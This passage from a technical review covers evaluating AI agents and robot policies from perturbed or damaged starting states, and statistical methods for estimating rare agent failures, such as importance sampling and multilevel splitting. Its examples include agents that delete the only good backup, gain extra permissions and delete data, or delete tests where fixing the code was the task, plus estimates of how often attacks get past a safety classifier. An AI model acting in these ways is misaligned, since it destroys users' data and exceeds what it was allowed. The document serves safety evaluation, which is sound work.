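Bang and colleagues injected subtler errors in a second experiment. They replayed successful runs to a chosen step, then told a model of the same kind to lead each run off course. The agent then had to return to the earlier state. Without explicit instructions to go back, EvoCUA-32B did so less than 1% of the time on average. Adding those instructions raised the success rate by about 18 percentage points on average across models, so the agents had some ability to recover that they didn't use unprompted. However, the group discarded cases where the damaged screen looked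 very similar to the original, which excluded many of the silent errors that agents find hardest to notice.

Perturbations in robot tests can vary greatly in realism. In *EgoRecovery*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) placed objects in failed positions by hand, such as a cup brush that had missed its cup, and asked a real robot to finish the task. Their basic policy, trained on 50 successful demonstrations per task, averaged 37.5% from normal starts and 0% from failure starts on four tasks. Adding 300 demonstrations of people succeeding raised the average from normal starts to 45.0% but left the average from failure starts at 0%. These results show that better ordinary performance needn't bring any ability to recover. However, when every score is zero, an evaluator can't tell which failed positions are worse. The testers also chose the positions themselves, and the robot might seldom cause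 them in normal use.

FSR-Bench, which Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *CARE*, bases its perturbations on failures that robots actually produced. Its construction has four steps:

1. Several ordinary policies attempt the tasks, and the experimenters keep the failures.
2. For each stage, such as grasping or placing, they estimate how far objects ended up from where they should have been, in position and angle.
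3. They draw a new deviation from that distribution and insert it into a normal run at the same stage.
4. They let the simulated physics play out, and the resulting state becomes the start.

The benchmark has 21 easy scenarios, which usually need one correction, and 15 hard ones, such as a tipped object or a blocked target. Each policy gets 100 easy trials and 100 hard trials on each of the five tasks. The robot policy π₀ recovered in 38.8% of easy trials and 15.8% of hard ones. With Xiao and colleagues' system for monitoring and correcting each stage, these rates rose to 57.2% and 21.2%.

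These starts should be more realistic than ones with arbitrary offsets, but they represent the failures of a mixture of policies. A policy that grips more firmly than the others might drop fewer objects and tip more of them. The designers also chose to split the trials evenly between easy and hard. If 95% of the failures in a workplace were easy ones, the monitored policy would recover from about 55% of all failures, compared with the 39% given by a plain average of its two scores.

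Moving objects or cameras before a task begins is a milder perturbation, since nothing has gone wrong yet. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) reports that specialised robot policies often lose much of their success on LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-MAX, two suites that vary familiar manipulation tasks in these ways. Such a loss shows that a policy depends on the layout it learned, but not whether it could pick up an object it has just dropped.

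General-purpose models may behave differently from specialised policies after an error. When Du and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra control robots directly on 12 benchmarks, it succeeded in 75.1% of episodes with no failed actions and 40.3% of those with one or two. Half of its successful episodes included at least one failed action. These failures arose during ordinary runs, so they are more realistic than staged ones. But the 35-point gap doesn't measure how much they reduced success, because harder tasks cause more failed actions and would have lower success rates anyway.

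### States found by adversarial search

An evaluator can also use a program to search for difficult starting states. The program changes part of the state, such as a file, an old note or the remaining budget, then runs the agent and keeps the changes that make the agent do worse. After many rounds, it may find a combination that no engineer would have tried, such as a misleading note that makes the agent do worse only when a particular test is already broken.

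A search can show that a harmful state exists, but not how often the agent will meet it, because the search selects for harmful states. Finding none is weak evidence of safety, since the search covers only the kinds of change its designer allowed.

Chance can also make ordinary states look hard. Suppose a search runs the agent once from each of 1,000 states, and the agent has a 95% chance of success from every one. About 50 runs will fail, and a report on those 50 "hard starts" would show a success rate of 0%. The evaluator should run each of them again, say five times, and use only the new results. The chance of failing at least four of the five is about 3 in 100,000 from an ordinary state, and 74% from a state where the agent fails 80% of the time.

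A search will also find states where the agent fails only because of a mistake in the test. If the grader rejects correct work whenever a certain folder exists, the search will soon produce states that contain that folder. States from a search therefore need more checking than any others before someone treats them as evidence about the agent.

### Whether the state can occur

A difficult starting state should pass four checks. The first is whether the agent could ever be in that state. A state saved from a real run passes automatically, at least for the agent that produced it. For a constructed state, the evaluator should be able to describe a sequence of events that leads to it from an ordinary start, which can include actions by users and other programs. If an evaluator fills a server's backup disk but leaves a monitoring log that lists the disk as 60% empty, the agent faces a contradiction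 that might never arise in practice.

FSR-Bench lets the simulation run after the perturbation, so a displaced object falls or comes to rest. This makes the starting state more physically plausible, but not necessarily likely. To estimate how likely the state is, the evaluator needs to know how often full runs reach it, or needs a sample of deployment records.

### Whether the task can still be completed

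If an agent starts from a state where the goal can't be reached, its failure isn't evidence of poor recovery. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested for such states by replay. On τ-bench, they applied the reference solution to a fresh database to get the target result. They then searched each failed run for the agent's earliest change after which the reference actions could no longer produce that result. If there was no such change, the agent had stopped while the goal was still reachable.

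The share of failures with a point of no return varied enormously:

| Test | Agent | Failed runs | Failures with a point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, retail | Llama 3.1 8B | 442 | 2.3% |
| τ-bench, airline | Llama 3.1 8B | 154 | 36.4% |
| τ-bench, airline | Mistral 24B | 30 | 0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | CoderForge-32B | 198 | 7.6% |
| τ²-bench, retail | GPT-4.1 | 60 | 63.3% |
| τ²-bench, telecom | GPT-4.1 | 199 | 87.4% |

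So if an evaluator saved the final state of each failed run as a new starting state, the task could still be completed from most of Llama's retail failures but from very few of GPT-4.1's telecom failures. The share of completable states depends on both the agent and the task, so the evaluator can't assume it will be the same in another test.

The replay test can be too strict because it only tries the reference actions. An agent that has turned on roaming for the wrong line could turn it off again and continue, but a reference solution written for a clean database has no step for that. Dokme and colleagues also looked for repairs. They carried out a working fix for 57 of their 129 errors, proved from the environment's code that 15 could not be fixed, and left the remaining 57 as unknown.

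These labels greatly affect the score. With a repair plan, GPT-6.1-sol recovered from 20 of the 75 customer service and tool-use states (27%). All 20 were among the 37 states with a demonstrated fix, so its rate on those was 54%. No model corrected an error that the group had proved impossible to fix. For 12 of the 57 errors with a known fix, every model failed at every level of help, so a low score can also reflect weakness in the model.

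States that an agent cannot repair are still worth testing, but they need a different definition of success. After an irreversible payment, the right response may be to stop, tell the user and prevent further harm. An evaluator should score these runs separately instead of counting them as failed repairs.

### Whether the replay reproduces the state

Replaying recorded actions doesn't always lead to the same state. A page may load more slowly, an update may move a button, or a command may depend on the network. Hu and colleagues turned off automatic updates and notifications, and required each replay to match the state recorded in the original run. Dokme and colleagues compared tool outputs, database values and hashes (short codes that change if the data changes), and rejected 15 candidate customer service states they could not restore exactly.

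For their error-injection tests, Bang and colleagues replayed each successful run three times and kept it only if every replay succeeded. They kept about 64% of the runs. On OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, they kept 1,921 of 2,733 runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only 227 of 1,277 for the small model UI-TARS-1.5-7B.

Strict filters make the remaining tests trustworthy but less typical. If an agent's worst failures come from slow pages and unreliable connections, the filters will remove those runs because they can't be replayed. A snapshot of the whole machine avoids some of this loss because the earlier steps don't have to be repeated, though it can't restore outside services. Whichever method evaluators use, they should report how many candidate starting states failed the check and what kinds of task they came from.

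### Whether the history matches the environment

An agent chooses its actions partly based on its record of earlier ones. If that record describes a different state from the one the evaluator has restored, the agent may fail because it relied on the record. Bang and colleagues describe an agent that had to change the font in a document. In the restored state, a terminal window covered the font menu, but the agent scrolled for the font as if the menu were still open.

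An evaluator can easily create mismatches like this by accident, for example by restoring a repository from Tuesday with a conversation from Wednesday, or by repairing an old mistake in the files but leaving the message in which the agent made it. To check, the evaluator can take the last few statements in the history that describe the environment, such as "all tests pass" or "the file is saved", and confirm that each one is as true now as it was in the original run. The evaluator only needs to remove contradictions they introduced, and should keep any false beliefs the agent may have had at the time.

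### Dividing 200 runs among three kinds of start

Suppose a company wants to test a coding agent that will work through a queue of bugs without resetting the repository between them, and it can do 200 runs. One reasonable plan is to start 80 runs from clean states, 60 from self-made states and 60 from damaged states.

The evaluator finds 60 pairs of bugs in overlapping code, where either bug could be fixed first, and tosses a coin to decide the order in each pair. The agent tries to fix the first bug in a clean repository, then starts on the second in the repository as it left it, even if the first fix failed. This gives 60 runs from clean states and 60 from states the agent made itself. Because the order is random, neither group should have harder bugs on average, so the evaluator doesn't need a separate control.

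The evaluator prepares 20 damaged starting states from incident reports and other agents' failures, such as a half-finished database migration or a note that wrongly describes a bug as fixed. Each state must pass the four checks, and an engineer demonstrates that the task is still possible. The agent gets three runs from each damaged state and one run at the same task from an undamaged state, which uses the last 80 runs. The evaluator chooses all the states before seeing any results from them, and keeps the ones that turn out to be easy.

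The results might look like this:

| Start | Runs | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, first bug of each pair | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| Self-made, second bug of each pair | 60 | 36 | 60% |
| Damaged, 20 states three times each | 60 | 15 | 25% |
| Clean, same tasks as the damaged starts | 20 | 16 | 80% |

The agent loses 20 points when it works in its own repositories, with a 95% range of roughly 4 to 36 points, so the plan can detect a large effect but not measure it precisely. The plan also covers only the second job in a queue. To learn about the fifth, the evaluator could replace the 60 pairs with 24 chains of five bugs, which would take the same number of runs but cover fewer separate repositories.

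The 60 damaged runs cover only 20 states, so they provide less evidence than 60 independent runs would. With independent runs, the 95% range for the 25% success rate would be about 16% to 37%. If the agent always succeeds from some states and always fails from the others, the repeats add no information about the average, and the range is about 11% to 47%. The repeats are meant to distinguish states where the agent always fails from those where it sometimes fails. An evaluator who cares more about the average would do better to run 60 different states once each.

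### Why the raw average is not a deployment failure rate

The agent fails in 85 of the 200 runs, or 42.5%. This average depends on the mix of starting states, which the evaluator chose.

A forecast needs the share of real jobs that begin in each kind of state. Suppose deployment records put it at 30% clean, 68% self-made and 2% damaged. The expected failure rate is then

0.30 × 0.20 + 0.68 × 0.40 + 0.02 × 0.75 = 34.7%.

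Even the weighted figure assumes that the tested states represent their groups. The self-made starts came from the agent's own work and weren't selected for difficulty, so the 40% failure rate is a fair estimate for second jobs of this kind. The damaged states came from a list of states chosen because they looked dangerous. Their 75% failure rate applies to those 20 states and could be far too high for the milder damage that makes up most of the 2%. Dokme and colleagues similarly warn that their dataset deliberately balances different kinds of error, so it doesn't show how often agents make them.

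In this forecast, damaged states account for only 1.5 of the 34.7 percentage points. If failures from those states include erasing the only copy of a customer's data, the company should look at them separately, even though they add little to the total.

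## Estimating how likely a rare failure is

The simplest way to estimate how often an agent will fail in deployment is to repeat ordinary runs and count the failures. When failures are too rare to count, an evaluator has to combine results from different situations, or make failures more frequent in the test and then correct the estimate for the change.

### What a record with no failures shows

If an agent fails with probability p on each run, the chance that it completes n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit on the failure rate of about

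3/n.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. After 300 runs without a failure, the agent could still fail 1% of the time. Over 100 deployed runs, an agent with that failure rate has a 63% chance of failing at least once.

Suppose a company wants 95% confidence that the chance of any failure in 100 deployed runs is at most 5%. It needs about 5,840 test runs with no failures, or about 58 for every deployed run. The ratio is the same for larger deployments, so an agent that will be run a million times would need about 58 million test runs with no failures.

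The limit applies only if the test runs start from the same mix of states as deployed runs and last as long. An evaluator who fixes a failure also has to restart the count, because the earlier runs tested a different agent. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note that an acceptance rule chosen after seeing the results needs its own calibration. For example, an evaluator might run batches of 300 runs until one contains no failures. An agent that fails 1% of the time would have about an even chance of passing within 14 batches.

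### Weighting each situation by how often it occurs

Hard starts can help when a failure happens mainly in situations that ordinary runs seldom enter. The forecast is again a weighted average. If each job involves exactly one situation, then

overall failure rate = Σ w(s) f(s), summed over all situations s,

where w(s) is the share of jobs that involve situation s, taken from deployment records or full runs, and f(s) is the agent's failure rate there, which hard starts can measure.

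Suppose an agent looks after a company's servers:

| Situation | Share of jobs | Failure rate | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 95% | 0.02% | 0.019% |
| An earlier job has broken a script | 4.9% | 1% | 0.049% |
| The backup disk is full | 0.1% | 60% | 0.060% |
| All jobs | 100% | | 0.128% |

The full disk affects one job in a thousand but causes nearly half of the failures. If it affected 1% of jobs instead, the overall failure rate would be 0.67%, about five times as high. Doubling the failure rate in ordinary work would raise it only to 0.147%.

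The smallest weight is also the hardest to measure. If the 0.1% comes from two full disks in 2,000 job records, its 95% range is 0.012% to 0.36%, which puts the overall failure rate between 0.075% and 0.28%. If the 60% failure rate from a full disk comes from 50 test runs, its range is 45% to 74%, which moves the overall rate only between 0.113% and 0.142%. More tests from a full disk would help very little. Reading another 18,000 job records would help more. If these brought the count to 20 full disks in 20,000 jobs, uncertainty in the weight would leave the overall rate between 0.10% and 0.16%.

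A job may also involve several situations, or the same one more than once. In that case, w(s) is the average number of times situation s occurs per job, and the sum is the expected number of failures per job. For rare failures, this is only slightly higher than the chance of at least one failure in a job.

Sometimes nobody can know a weight in advance. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a large group of users will get a language model to break its safety rules. This depends on what share of them try, so the paper repeats the estimate for different shares. A company could do the same for full disks to see how common they would have to be before the agent became too risky to use.

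### Situations that nobody has seen yet

The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next job will involve a situation missing from the records:

chance of a new situation ≈ number of situations seen exactly once / number of jobs observed.

The reason is that a job whose situation appears only once in the records would look new when compared with all the other jobs. If 12 situations each appear once in 2,000 records, this is true of 12 jobs, so about 0.6% of future jobs should involve a situation not in the records.

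The agent's failure rate in those jobs is unknown. If it failed in half of them, those failures would add 0.3 percentage points to the 0.128% from known situations, more than tripling the total. By the 3/n rule, any one situation that never appears in 2,000 records probably affects at most 0.15% of jobs, but many such situations together can affect a much larger share.

The estimate depends on how finely the evaluator sorts the jobs. Almost everything will look new if the evaluator treats a full disk on Monday as a different situation from a full disk on Tuesday. Grouping full and failing disks together as "disk problems" would hide an important difference. The estimate is also based on future jobs resembling the recorded ones, so it can't account for a new customer or a software update.

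### Making rare events common and correcting for it

Importance sampling makes rare events more frequent in the test and weights each run to correct for the change. The weight is the run's probability under normal conditions divided by its probability in the test.

Suppose an agent calls a payment service once per run. The service fails on one call in 1,000, and the evaluator wants to know how often the agent then pays twice. The evaluator sets a simulated service to fail 10% of the time and does 1,000 runs. About 100 include a service failure, and in 40 of those the agent pays twice. Each of the 40 has a weight of 0.001/0.1 = 0.01, so the estimated rate of double payments is

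40 × 0.01 / 1,000 = 0.04%.

At the normal failure rate, 1,000 runs would include only about one service failure and probably no double payments.

The method becomes less reliable in longer runs because the weights multiply. If the agent calls the service 50 times per run, a run with no service failures has a weight of (0.999/0.9)⁵⁰, or about 185, while a run with five has a weight of about one in 100 million. Under normal conditions, 95% of runs would have no service failures, but only 0.5% of the test runs do. If the agent sometimes pays twice for a reason unrelated to service failures, the test will miss most of those cases, and each one it includes will raise the estimate sharply.

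The evaluator can also change the model instead of its environment. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train an altered copy of a language model to produce a rare event more often. Each output's weight is the product, over all its tokens, of the token's probability in the original model divided by its probability in the copy. Yang and colleagues show that the squared relative error of the resulting estimate is

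(1 − r + D) / (rN),

where r is how often the copy produces the event and N is the number of samples. D measures how unevenly the copy has raised the chances of the different ways the event can happen, and is zero if it has raised them all by the same factor. With r = 20% and N = 1,000, the relative error is 6% when D is 0 and 23% when D is 10.

D is difficult to measure because the samples come from the altered copy. If the event can happen in a way that the copy almost never produces, the weights can look stable even though the estimate is much too low.

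### Multilevel splitting, step by step

Splitting leaves the agent and its environment as they are, and restarts runs that have moved closer to failure. López (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control*, describes the procedure for wireless networks. For the server agent, the failure might be deleting the only good backup, with four levels of progress towards it: the backup disk passes 90% full, a backup fails for lack of space, the agent starts cleaning the disk, and the agent deletes the only good copy. The evaluator then does the following:

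1. Start 1,000 runs from ordinary states. Stop each one when the disk passes 90% full or the run reaches its time limit. For each run that gets to 90%, save everything needed to continue it.
2. Draw 1,000 starts at random from the saved states, using some of them several times. Continue each with fresh randomness until a backup fails or the original time limit runs out, and save the states where backups failed.
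3. Repeat this for the remaining levels, each time starting from the states saved at the level before.
4. Multiply the shares of runs that reached each level.

If 10% of runs succeed in reaching each level from the one before, the estimated failure rate is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. López gives an approximation for the squared relative error, where pₖ is the share that reaches level k and M is the number of runs per level:

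Σ (1 − pₖ)/(pₖM) = 4 × 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.036.

The relative error is the square root of this, about 19%. For plain repetition, the squared relative error is (1 − p)/(pN), so the same precision would take about 280,000 full runs, compared with 4,000 partial runs for splitting. With only 4,000 full runs, the evaluator would have a 67% chance of seeing no failures.

The 19% somewhat understates the error because the approximation ignores the connections between levels. The 1,000 runs towards the second level start from only about 100 saved states, and by the last level many runs may descend from the same few early runs. The evaluator can estimate the real error by repeating the whole procedure several times and comparing the results.

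The spacing of the levels also matters. Two levels of 1% each, with 2,000 runs per level, use the same total number of runs but give a relative error of 31%. If each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past a level, there is a 37% chance that none of 1,000 runs will, which makes the estimate zero. López avoids this by starting runs at each level until enough get past it, within a fixed total budget.

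In López's simulated network, a failure was a delay that stayed above a critical threshold for five seconds. The levels were reaching a tenth of that threshold, reaching the threshold, staying above it for 2.5 seconds, and staying above it for all five. The limit of 5 million simulation steps allowed about 4,167 complete runs, so plain repetition could not give a nonzero estimate below about 1 in 4,000. With the same number of steps, splitting gave estimates several orders of magnitude below that.

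Evaluators can also use the saved states to compare safeguards. López restarts the network from states just after the delay becomes critical and tries several recovery policies from each one. An evaluator could do the same for an agent by continuing from every saved full-disk state with and without a rule that the agent must ask before deleting backups.

### Why the starts have to come from the agent's own runs

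Each share in the product should be the chance of reaching the next level, averaged over the states in which runs actually reach the current one. States saved from ordinary runs come in the right proportions, unlike most hand-picked sets.

Suppose that 90% of the runs that reach a full disk have recently read the backup instructions, and the agent then deletes the only good copy 1% of the time. In the other 10%, it hasn't read them and deletes the copy half the time. The correct share is

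0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%.

An evaluator who builds one starting state with the instructions in the conversation and one without would get an average of 25.5%, while building only the first would give 1%. Weighting the two results by their real proportions, 90% and 10%, gives the correct share, but the evaluator would have to observe runs that reach a full disk to find those proportions.

A cause that persists throughout a run can produce an even larger error. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues construct an example in which one hidden variable decides the outcome of every attempt. Suppose the variable is an outage that affects 1% of runs, and a dangerous task has two milestones that the agent always passes during an outage and never passes otherwise. The agent then completes the task in 1% of runs. If each milestone test starts from a prepared state with its own 1% chance of an outage, multiplying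 the two pass rates gives 1 in 10,000. If the second test instead starts from states saved from runs that passed the first milestone, all of those states include the outage. The agent then always passes the second milestone, and the product is the correct 1%.

The continuations must also be able to differ. If the model always gives the same reply to the same input and nothing else varies, restarting from one state 50 times gives the same result every time.

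### What researchers have tried on language models

In *Estimating the probabilities of rare outputs in language models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) asked how often a random input would make a very small language model choose a particular next token. To find the true rates, they tried about 4.3 billion inputs from each of eight distributions. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used these rates to compare methods on tokens that came up between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. Importance sampling that searched for inputs producing a given token often found none for the rarest tokens, so it estimated their rates as zero. A method that recombined the models' internal activations avoided zeros but overestimated the rates, especially for the rarest tokens.

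Parulekar and Liu also tried splitting, using internal activations as the states. Their estimates were less biased overall but varied more from token to token, and some were far too low. They trace specific underestimates to the distribution they used to generate activations, which they had fitted to real activations but which didn't match the rarest ones. Hand-picked starting states have the same weakness. The method that tended to overestimate scored better when underestimates were penalised heavily, so the better choice depends on which error would do more harm.

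Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, measured how often individual queries produced an unwanted response, then used extreme value statistics to extrapolate the risk over many more queries. According to Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Jones and colleagues tested the production models Claude 3 and 3.5, which makes theirs the most realistic of these studies in terms of the model. But the forecast depends on the highest response rates in the test set following the same pattern as those in deployment. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead describes fine-tuning a model so that forecasts from a few tasks match its worst performance on many.

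Dorman and colleagues searched for whole passages from TinyStories-8M, a model with about 8 million parameters that writes children's stories, that were unusually hard to read or had unusually low or high probability. Their method repeatedly cuts a passage, has the model rewrite the rest, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that favours extreme passages. Weights then correct for this bias. Yang and colleagues tested the method on events with known probabilities and found it accurate for moderately rare ones, but it produced no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000. They were comparing it with their own method, although they gave Dorman's method 38% more computing.

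The *SCARCE* method is a form of splitting for cases where nobody can write down a measure of progress. It instead learns a score from labelled examples of failures and normal cases. Wang and colleagues applied it to the internal states of Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model that judges whether conversations are safe, to estimate how often attacks would succeed. When at least one user in 1,000 was an attacker, the estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average. The reference values had a margin of error of about 28%, so this good agreement doesn't show that the estimates are accurate to within 2.6%.

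High scores and real failures don't match perfectly, so *SCARCE* can multiply the estimated chance of a high score by precision divided by recall. If 80% of high-scoring cases are failures and half of all failures score high, the factor is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. Measuring this factor requires labelled failures from the population of interest, which don't exist for a failure that an agent has never produced.

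Yang and colleagues checked accuracy most thoroughly. They estimated the probabilities of 319 events in outputs of 10 to 50 tokens from two older models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). Most of the events were the appearance of a particular token, because its true probability can be calculated precisely even when it is close to one in a billion. For events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million in 50-token outputs from GPT-2, their method needed about 1,100 samples to get within a factor of ten of the true rate 95% of the time, while plain repetition needed about 92 million. Training the altered model took another 38,400 outputs per event, but the method still used about 950 times less computation in total.

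The advantage was much smaller for events with several parts. For three words appearing in a fixed order, at a rate of about 1 in 800,000, the method reduced the computation needed by a factor of 35. For three words in any order, at about 1 in 270,000, the factor was 11. These events were less rare, which explains part of the difference. When the event occurred about once in 400 outputs, training the altered model made the method use nearly 60 times as much computation as plain repetition.

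### Why these methods are hard to use on agents

None of these sampling studies tested an agent that uses tools over many steps. The closest work is milestone testing of dangerous capabilities, including Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues' reanalysis, but those tests start from states that people prepared. The studies with verified probabilities used very short outputs, while a long agent run can use millions of tokens.

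One obstacle is that splitting needs a measure of progress towards failure. Dengler, Budde and Carnevali's *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) calls the choice of this measure the main factor in how efficient splitting is. In their example, a system fails only if its backup power supply breaks before the mains does. Two states with the same parts working can be very different distances from failure, depending on how soon each part will break next. Similarly, two repositories might each have three failing tests, but the agent might be about to fix the code in one and delete the tests in the other.

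The ideal measure would be the chance of eventually failing from the current state. Calculating it exactly would require considering every possible continuation, and Yang and colleagues note that GPT-2 has about 10⁴⁷ possible outputs of just 10 tokens. At the start of a run, this chance is also the number the evaluator wants to estimate. A model could learn to approximate it from past runs, but if a failure happens once in a million runs, getting one example would take about a million ordinary runs.

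Some failures have no intermediate stages, such as when an agent deletes a database with one mistaken command. In these cases, every run that reaches the first level has also failed, so splitting has no advantage over plain repetition.

For importance sampling, Yang and colleagues suggest a less demanding substitute, which is to make a necessary condition of the failure more common. If the failure is that an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes important data, the altered model could issue delete commands more often. Many of those runs won't be failures, but that only wastes some samples. Choosing a condition that leaves out some of the ways the agent can fail, such as overwriting data instead of deleting it, is much worse, because the test will rarely include those failures and the estimate will usually be too low.

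Splitting also requires an environment that the evaluator can save and restart, but snapshots don't cover outside services or sent messages. Simulated services can replace some of these, but the evaluator must then show that they behave like the real ones. Yang and colleagues' version of importance sampling instead requires access to the model's weights, which a company that rents a model usually doesn't have. The company can still raise the failure rate of a simulated service, because that requires no access to the model.

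An estimate for a very rare failure is also hard to check. Yang and colleagues calculate that measuring the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to within 10% by plain repetition would take about 100 billion runs. An evaluator can instead try splitting first on a related but more common failure. For example, if the server agent deletes an old but replaceable backup in 1% of runs, the evaluator can measure that rate to within about 20% with 2,500 ordinary runs. They can then see whether splitting gives a similar estimate before relying on it for the loss of the only good copy.

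All these methods need a check that decides whether a run failed, so they can't estimate the rate of failures that nobody has defined. If the agent emails the contents of backups to the wrong person, a check that looks for deleted backups won't detect it. Even for a known failure, the check has to be very accurate. If it detects only half of the failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after 300 clean results is 2%, not 1%. If it wrongly flags one good run in 1,000, and the failure happens once in 10,000 runs, there will be about ten false alarms for each real failure.

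People can find new kinds of failure by reading a random sample of complete runs without a fixed list of problems to look for. If they find nothing wrong in 300 runs, they can be 95% confident, by the 3/n rule, that at most 1% of runs contain a problem they would have recognised.
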